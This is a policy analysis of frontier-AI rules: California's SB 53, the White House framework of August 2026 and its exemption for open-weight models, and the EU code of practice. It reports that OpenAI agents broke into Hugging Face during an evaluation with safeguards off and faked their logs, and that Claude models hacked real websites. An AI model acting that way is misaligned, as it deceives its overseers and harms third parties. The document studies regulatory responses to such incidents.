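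Whether the rule on deception applied is less clear than most of the coverage suggested. Agents that fake their logs are plausibly deceiving their developer. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The remaining question is whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state could have argued that it did, since agents that break into one company unaided might do the same to a hospital or a power grid. Snow gave the Office's view before METR had published its findings.

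The break-in fell outside the reporting duty because it did not meet the law's severity threshold, not because it involved internal use. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and use as well as its deployment, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. The limit on severity is partly deliberate. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes the reporting duty as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

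A mandatory report would also have been confidential. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the public gets only a yearly summary with the names removed. Publicity helped in this case, because the news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which a confidential report to the state would probably not have done. Anthropic found 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended internet access, including three in which Claude models hacked real websites.

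Other laws still apply to OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and the state sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the incident. It would have required yearly outside audits, which might have found the irregular activity sooner but could easily have missed something that began in May.

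### The amendments OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. The changes would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while the models were still in training or evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting round internal controls (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

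OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would not require actual harm. The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits, but an attack on the developer's own computers does not, since it involves no third party. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. That incident would fit only if the agents could have reached confidential information.

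The request still concerns "frontier models", so the new duty would not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026 unless the legislature also changed the compute threshold. SB 53 is also unclear about unfinished models. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer could argue that a model halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations is not yet a frontier model. Explicitly including models in training, as OpenAI proposes, would resolve this ambiguity.

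California's yearly review of the statute's definitions can't fix the harm threshold, because "critical safety incident" is not among the definitions listed for review in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. A week later, the state released what *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

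Some observers suspected OpenAI's motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quoted Darren Kimura, a technology executive, who said that large companies may already have the systems and money to absorb the costs while their competitors may not. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August until it had stronger security, and it described the new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". Having already paid for these safeguards, OpenAI would gain if its rivals had to pay for them too.

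How far the suspicion is justified depends on which developers the amendment would cover. If it applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, it would affect rivals such as Google and Anthropic, which can afford it. SB 53's existing duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, so a monitoring duty attached to it would also cover well-funded start-ups. That seems right in this case, because a start-up's agents can do as much damage to a third party as OpenAI's did. OpenAI's self-interest is a weak argument against the rule, though it is a reason to check the drafting.

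### What a release-based framework misses

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, and access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company's entire staff could therefore use a model for a year before the company had to publish a report on it.

Using a model inside a company poses different risks from releasing it. Fewer people can use the model, and the developer knows who they are, so there is less danger that a stranger will use it to make a weapon. But staff may give an agent access that no customer's agent would have, such as to unpublished code, large numbers of chips and the systems that train other models. Safeguards may also be unfinished, or deliberately turned off, as they were in OpenAI's test. Anthropic's risk report of August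 2026 describes a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that report also covered a model that Anthropic intends to keep for internal use only. Anthropic calls it Model 2 and describes it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". It scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which is about a month of ordinary progress. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A framework that applied only at release would never cover Model 2, although it is better than the public models at the work most likely to speed up AI development.

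The gap between internal and public models may be growing. Anthropic's December charts, as reported by 机器之心, show three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic may still be preparing them for release.

### The incentive to keep a model inside

Duties that begin at release make release more expensive than internal use. Suppose a hypothetical developer has a new model worth $50 million to it as a research tool. Selling access would bring in another $25 million, but rivals would learn from the model's outputs, which would reduce the value of the developer's lead by $18 million. Release would therefore be worth an extra $7 million before the framework's tests and paperwork, which cost $10 million, so the developer would be $3 million better off keeping the model internal.

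| When the $10 million falls due | Value if released | Value if kept inside | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $57 million | $50 million | Release |
| At release | $47 million | $50 million | Keep inside |
| At first staff use | $47 million | $40 million | Release |

The cost is the same in the last two rows, and only its timing changes the decision. When the developer has to pay before its staff can use the model, it saves nothing by withholding the model from the public.

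For a company's main product the effect is probably small, because sales bring in far more than the tests cost. It matters more for a model like Model 2, which is only slightly better than what customers already have. There is no evidence that release duties influenced Anthropic's decision, and its own report covered the model anyway. Thezvi suggests the model might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

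In a milder form, the incentive is to delay a release. If a developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in July, a report due at release arrives after six months of use. By then the model may have written much of the code for its successor. Holding back a dangerous model can be the safest choice for the public, so a framework shouldn't penalise developers for doing so. But if holding the model back also spares the developer the assessment, the framework creates a perverse incentive.

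### Provisions that do reach internal use

Several frameworks and laws have rules for models that nobody outside the company can use. They differ most in who learns the result.

| Provision | What triggers it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | A schedule of three to six months, or release of a significantly more capable model | The public |
| OpenAI's review, in place by November 2026 | A model moving from research to staff use | OpenAI |
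| European code of practice | The start of training, then checks throughout the model's life | The EU AI Office, mainly through a report due before the model goes on the market |
| SB 53's internal-use summaries | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, summarised every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

Anthropic's reports give outsiders the most to examine. The August report and its accompanying documents ran to 186 pages, and thezvi, who had been sceptical of the exercise, concluded that Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. The report described the situation on 15 July, so its information was already ageing. It also left cyberattacks out of its main threats, which is odd given that the Hugging Face break-in happened that summer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside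 review of a report but had not done so for this one.

OpenAI's review comes earlier in a model's life and, unlike a scheduled report, can stop staff from using a model until the problems are fixed. But the review applies when a model leaves research, so the models would not have undergone it before the July break-in if they were still in research. The Preparedness Framework's safeguards during development did not help much either, because OpenAI did not classify any model as "Critical" until August.

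The European wording covers models from the earliest point. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that want to follow the code, quotes European Commission guidelines under which a model's life begins when its main training run starts. Developers must assess its risks continuously from then on, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. But they have to send the AI Office a full report only once the model is put on the market, so they might assess a model that stays inside the company for years without submitting one.

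In California, a large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally, a word the statute does not define. The state receives only a summary of whatever assessments the developer carries out. Only officials with a specific need to know can see these summaries, and unlike incident reports, they are not covered in any annual public report. This secrecy has a purpose, since a detailed description of a company's unreleased models and their weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, but it also means that a vague summary may never reach anyone who knows enough to criticize it.

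These provisions can reinforce each other. If OpenAI assesses the catastrophic risk of internal use when it reviews a model before staff can use it, SB 53 requires the company to send the state a summary of that assessment. At least the state then sees part of what the voluntary review produced.

### The cost of checking every checkpoint

The main objection to covering internal models is that there are too many of them. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and researchers test them, modify them and discard most of them. A large company may also train hundreds of small experimental models. If each needed approval before anyone could use it, research would slow drastically, including safety research.

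The usual compromise is to require checks only when something important changes. METR's example framework calls for light, possibly automated tests at each doubling of effective compute and after each stage of later training. It also requires them before new teams get access, the model gets new tools, or it runs significant internal operations, and when it shows new abilities on standard tests. A full assessment follows if the changes are material.

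If a training run produces 200 checkpoints and a light test takes two days, testing every checkpoint would take 400 days. Testing only at each doubling of effective compute, starting from a sixteenth of the final amount, would take four tests. One more test for each of two later training stages, two new teams, two new tools and one significant internal operation would bring the total to eleven tests, or 22 days.

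No single trigger would be enough. A trigger based on how many staff use a model would catch a chatbot that ten thousand employees use to tidy up their emails, but miss an agent that five researchers have put in charge of a computing cluster. A trigger based on permissions would catch the agent but miss a model with no special access that could give an employee detailed help with a biological weapon. A capability trigger is meant to catch that model. Companies would still decide what counts as "significant", as they do with updates to released models.

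In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during the kind of test that a capability trigger requires, with their safeguards turned off so that the test could measure their full abilities. Better triggers would not solve this problem, and more frequent testing under the same conditions would have created more opportunities for a break-in. Frameworks that require dangerous tests therefore also need rules for running them, such as live monitoring of the agents and a check that the test environment is isolated. OpenAI's proposed amendments would partly address this, since they would apply while a model is still under evaluation.

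## The White House framework of August 2026 and its exclusion of open-weight models

The federal government was drafting a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Officials finished the framework at the start of August 2026 but kept the text private. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from people who attended a White House briefing or heard about the briefing from an attendee. These people say the framework does not apply to open-weight models.

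### The order of 2 June

The public part of the scheme is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director consults other officials, such as the National Cyber Director, and relies on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only mediocre hacking ability would therefore fall outside the order. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models.

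A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners' early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such models. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

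The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though many press reports described the period as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that the order sets no date for public release. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access lasts, so a model could in principle stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

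The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause limits only that section, and a general provision at the end of the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

### What the briefed sources reported

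On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies had seen a draft and proposed changes, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Even the companies that attended are therefore working largely from memory. The news reports rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may have a stake in which models the framework covers. However, several outlets independently reported that open models were exempt.

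Most of the details in the table come from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*.

| Subject | What sources reported | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | The meaning of both "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" |
| Open models | Excluded, and nothing in the text restricts them after release | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |
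| When to submit | As close to public release as possible | Whether officials would review an earlier version |
| Handling during review | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Reviewers | Officials from several agencies | Which agencies, and who has the final say |
| Incidents before release | No process for reporting them publicly | Whether companies must report them privately |

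Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, gives a narrower version of the first row, counting only capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking. People familiar with the matter told Ramkumar that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the government, while SpaceX and Meta might not. They also expected developers and the White House to disagree about which models were state of the art. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

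The reported definition could cover fewer models than the order does. Suppose the NSA sets its threshold at 60 points on the classified benchmark, the best model scores 90 and a new closed model scores 70. The new model would be above the threshold but hard to call state of the art. The 2023 White House pledge and the Seoul commitments had the same problem.

*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. There has been no public sign since then that they did. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials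 could have changed the text since August without outsiders finding out.

### Whether to exempt open-weight models

Supporters and critics of the exemption both base their arguments on the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that point. If the government finds a fault in a closed model after release, the developer can add a filter, cut off some customers or switch the model off. None of these measures works on copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded. The framework also provides for access by the government first, then partners, then perhaps the public, and this sequence depends on the developer being able to control access at every stage.

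This is a good reason not to write rules for open models after their release, but it doesn't justify skipping the review before release. Until publication, the developer of an open-weight model has the only copy and can show it to the government as easily as the developer of a closed model can. The review also matters more for open models, because it is the last chance to fix anything. Anthropic could take its newest models offline on the day the government demanded it, but a developer that had published the same models as open weights could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

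Chinese developers are another reason for the exemption. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American review was "never going to be the right tool" for them, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be on good terms with the government, which Chinese developers don't care about. The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using them.

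Hoefer is probably right about Chinese developers, but that doesn't explain why the framework exempts American ones, which do care what the government thinks of them. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, had staff at meetings on the framework where open models came up, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing. So Nvidia had access to the people making the decision, but there is no evidence that it asked for the exemption.

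Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. If a handful of companies controlled all the strongest models, they could set prices and decide who got access. Open models are the main check on that power, and an exemption spares their developers the expense of a review, which OpenAI can easily afford. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, thought the exemption could also boost Chinese open-source companies.

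It is also unclear whether the exemption helps American open-weight developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported for Fortune that some people in the industry think it could hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". That seems most likely with cautious customers such as banks and hospitals, and less likely with researchers who want to alter a model's parameters, since they can't do that with a closed model.

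The best argument for the exemption is that open models are behind. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported in August that open models did not yet match the top American models. On 16 October, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap was six to seven months in cyber, the area that the NSA's benchmark covers. For general ability, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

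When open models trail closed ones by months, reviewing only closed models can provide an early warning. Suppose trusted partners get a closed model two weeks before the public does, and an open model matches it six months after the closed model's public release. The partners then have about six and a half months to find and fix weaknesses in their software before anyone can download a model equally good at exploiting them. If the gap is three months, they have about three and a half. Most of that time comes from the gap, so the argument for exempting open models weakens as they catch up.

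Open-weight models may already be close enough to the best closed models for their exclusion to matter. Epoch AI's estimate implies that in mid-October the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of mid-March to mid-April. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and its hacking ability prompted the June order, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The estimate is too rough to show that open models had caught up with Mythos, but it suggests that closed models lead by only months.

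The exemption is therefore defensible for now, but it should depend on what open models can do, and as reported it doesn't. The government could apply the NSA's threshold to every American model and ask to review any model that exceeds it before release. This would not affect developers of weaker open models. Deleting the exemption would achieve much less, because an open model six months behind the leaders would still not be "state-of-the-art". European rules, by contrast, still apply to the most capable open models.

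### How developers could respond

The framework gives developers reasons to change how they release their models. There is good evidence for only some of these changes.

| Possible response | What is known | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights to avoid review | No known case | A developer with little to lose from publishing might do it |
| Releasing first to trusted partners | OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June, at the government's request | Leading developers might come to prefer it |
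| Submitting only near-final models | Officials encouraged it, according to people familiar with the briefing | Reviews may come too late to change how a developer trains or uses a model |

Publishing the weights would usually cost a developer much more than the review it avoids. For example, a leading developer might expect to sell a model for eight months at $100 million a month. A review that took up one of those months would cost it $100 million. If it published the weights instead, other companies could offer the same model, and it might keep only a fifth of its $800 million in sales, a loss of $640 million.

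A review could instead lead a chip company to publish its model, if giving the model away sells more chips. Suppose the closed model would earn $5 million a month, or $40 million in total, while publishing it would bring in an extra $38 million from chips. The company would keep the model closed if there were no review, but losing a month of revenue to a review would cut the closed model's earnings to $35 million and make publishing more profitable. This would be a perverse incentive, because the company would be choosing an irreversible release to avoid a safety test.

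Few companies are likely to be in that position. The company would need a state-of-the-art model so unprofitable that giving it away would cost almost nothing. Because the framework is voluntary, the company could also decline the review, so it would publish the weights only if declining seemed risky. Nvidia and other American companies were publishing open models before the framework existed, so their continuing to do so is not evidence that they are avoiding review.

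Staged release is much better documented. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, twelve days after the preview. This short delay is some evidence against the fear that early access will last indefinitely, but it came before officials had finished the framework, so it may not predict how they will use it.

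Just Security argues that leading developers might welcome a system in which they and the White House jointly control access to the strongest models, because it would protect them from competitors. Altman's reaction suggests otherwise, at least for OpenAI. OpenAI also said it did not think government-vetted access should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Companies that use the models have a clearer incentive to welcome such a system, because a software firm with early access to a strong hacking model can repair its products before its competitors know what the model can find. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order has no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of selection.

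The advice to submit near-final models is practical, because an early version may behave quite differently from the product and reviewing every checkpoint would overwhelm the reviewers. But by the time a model is nearly finished, its developer has already decided how to train it and may have used it internally for months. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

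The reported limits on employees' access could make this worse. Nolan takes them to mean that a company's own staff would have restricted use of the model during the review, making the framework one of the few to limit internal use. Axios' wording could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, a company that relies on the model for its own research has a reason to submit it as late as possible. For example, it could let its staff use the model from January to May, submit it on 1 June and release it on 1 July. The limits would then apply to one of the six months of internal use.

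### Secret criteria

The order classifies the NSA's benchmark. The framework is unclassified but also secret. An unnamed White House official said on 3 August "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". People who defended this secrecy to Mitchell cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

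Chilson's distinction seems right. A published benchmark would show foreign governments which hacking skills worry the NSA most. It would also let developers train their models to score slightly below the threshold, just as they can keep training compute slightly below a public limit such as 10^26 FLOP. These reasons for secrecy don't apply to rules about whom to contact, how long a review takes or whether open models qualify.

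Even the secret threshold gives established developers an advantage. Suppose a company submits three models that scored 40, 55 and 70 on its own hacking tests, and the NSA designates only the third. The company now knows the threshold is between 55 and 70 on its own scale, and each further submission narrows the range. The order also lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A new company has no past decisions or assessments to go on, so it can't tell whether a planned model will need a review that delays its release by a month.

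The order lets any developer find out whether its model is covered, but sources told Axios that basic questions, such as how to approach the government, remained unanswered. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Companies outside the briefing may stay out of the voluntary programme because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

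The results of reviews may also be secret. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without published results, outsiders can't infer the boundary from past decisions either.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that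 a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could entrench the largest developers' models. They also wanted Congress to see the text while working on AI legislation. They did not ask the government to include open models or otherwise change which models the framework covers.

Eight days earlier, the legal group Protect Democracy had sued four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) requests the text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for access to models, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. The group says that a vendor's customers can't tell whether the vendor has early access to a frontier model, and that independent open-source developers seem to have no way of becoming trusted partners. These are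 one side's allegations, but they are consistent with what journalists reported about the briefing.

A company that missed the briefing can't currently tell whether the framework is unclear about which models it covers or whether it just hasn't been told the rule. Publishing the framework would let the company find out. But if the text really leaves "state-of-the-art" undefined, publication would not settle which models are covered.

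### How voluntary the scheme is

In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export control law to require a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it suspended both models worldwide. Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days.

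The government had never used this power to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and said it was based on contested technical facts.

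OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress treats the letter as an implicit threat to every frontier developer and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the system as involuntary licensing in practice. The two think tanks come from different political camps.

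In June, the government was willing to take a model off the market, and OpenAI changed a launch when officials asked. These events don't show what happens to a company that declines a review under the August framework, which did not yet exist. There is no public record of any company declining. Anthropic was also an unusual target because it had been in a legal fight with the Department of Defense since February, which may have influenced the letter. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful with a model that strong.

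A developer's decision depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns about the model afterwards. The government's export powers make it riskier to stay out of the framework, so officials can ask for more than would be possible in an industry pledge. A full 30-day review would delay a model for longer than Anthropic's models were offline, but a developer can plan for a review. In June, Anthropic's customers lost a service they were already using, and nobody could tell them when it would return.

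A formal licence would be more coercive on paper, but developers might find it easier to deal with because they would know the requirements and could challenge a refusal in court. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, nobody knew in June what a company had to do to get approval, including the administration. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit with no basis in statute. That would do little to help a developer who receives an export letter with a 90-minute deadline, since few companies would risk defying it while they waited for a judge. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the government a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

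The pressure also works best on closed models, because the developer can switch them off when the government demands it. The Commerce Department could try to stop an American company from publishing a model's weights, but it would have to act before publication, and the company has no reason under the framework to show the government the model by then.

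## The European code of practice: partial signing, modified models and exemptions

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also a voluntary framework backed by government power, but both the code and the law are public. The EU AI Act imposes binding duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. The code describes one way to fulfil those duties, which still apply to developers that refuse to sign it.

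### What signing changes

The code dates from 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Signatories to this chapter promise to write a safety framework, assess each such model before putting it on the market, and send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

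The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what a company gains by signing.

| | Company that signs | Company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Apply | Apply |
| Showing compliance | Follow the code | Explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code |
| Supervision | The AI Office concentrates on whether the company follows the code | The AI Office may ask for more information and more access to models |
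| Fines | The Commission may count kept commitments in the company's favour | No such credit |

A company that signs the code can still break the law. The code is a stopgap until formal European standards are in place, and only those standards will create a legal presumption that a company complies.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

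### Which models pose systemic risk

The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models when the Act passed. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

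A developer can argue that its model should be exempt, but it usually has to show, with actual or forecast test results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model safe. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides, and end if it grants the exemption, unless the facts later change.

The level that counts as "most advanced" rises over time, as it does in the Seoul commitments, which use almost the same words. For example, Model B's developer held it back until September, by which time a rival's Model C had overtaken it. Under the Seoul definition, the developer could decide for itself that B was no longer covered, but if B took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the Act would keep it covered until the Commission agreed to remove it.

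The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Such models are hard to find because the developer of a new model below 10^25 currently has no duty to notify anyone.

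Distillation could produce capable models that fall below the compute threshold. Suppose a company uses another developer's model to generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains a 100-billion-parameter model on that text and nine trillion other tokens. The original model has a trillion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which counts unless the text is public, and training the new model takes 6 × 10^24. The original model's training doesn't count, so the total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold regardless of how capable the new model is.

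The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter worried more that the rules would cover too many models. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the chapter's text, they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They suggested, among other things, a higher threshold, a fast way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, and tests based on capabilities.

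Raising the threshold now looks like the worst of these options. At 10^26, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have escaped the presumption. A fast way to contest the presumption would exempt weak models one at a time and keep the strong ones covered, but AI Office staff would have to read every application. The drafters wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit, but McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the enforcement team the EU announced in July 2026 had 38.

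The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but the 10^25 presumption appears to remain in place. The Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says this delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

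### The one-third rule for modified models

Many European businesses adapt other companies' models instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that a business making only a small modification should not have to meet all the obligations. Under the guidelines, a business becomes a "provider", the company legally responsible for the modified model, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change usually counts as significant if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

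If the business can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The costs in the table assume Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour.

| Original model | Compute used to train it | Modifier becomes a provider above | Cost of that much compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.5 million |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $18 million |
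| An invented larger model | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $56 million |
| The same invented model, compute unknown | Above 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.6 million |

The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute rather than a fixed amount because training on the same extra text takes more compute in a larger model. For Llama, a third of the original compute is enough to train on about 5 trillion extra tokens. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

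Nearly all fine-tuning stays below the threshold, including some that makes a model much more dangerous. For example, a company could fine-tune Llama on 10 million tokens of examples that teach it to answer requests it used to refuse. This would take 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $34 of chip time. Reaching the threshold would take about 520,000 times as much compute. Giving a model new tools also stays below the threshold, because it takes no training compute.

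The best defence of the rule is that the original developer keeps its duties. Under the code, if its model poses systemic risk, the developer should have safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how it releases the model. Making one company responsible for foreseeable tampering is more practical than making thousands of businesses with customer-service bots file risk reports. The Commission sets the threshold where it thinks the original developer could no longer foresee the change in risk.

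This works better for closed models, whose developers can monitor customers' fine-tuning and stop it. The developer of an open-weight model can foresee that somebody will remove its refusals, but can act on that only before release. A trigger for modifications that weaken safeguards, regardless of the compute used, would cover a company that sells the modified model but would do little about an anonymous hobbyist.

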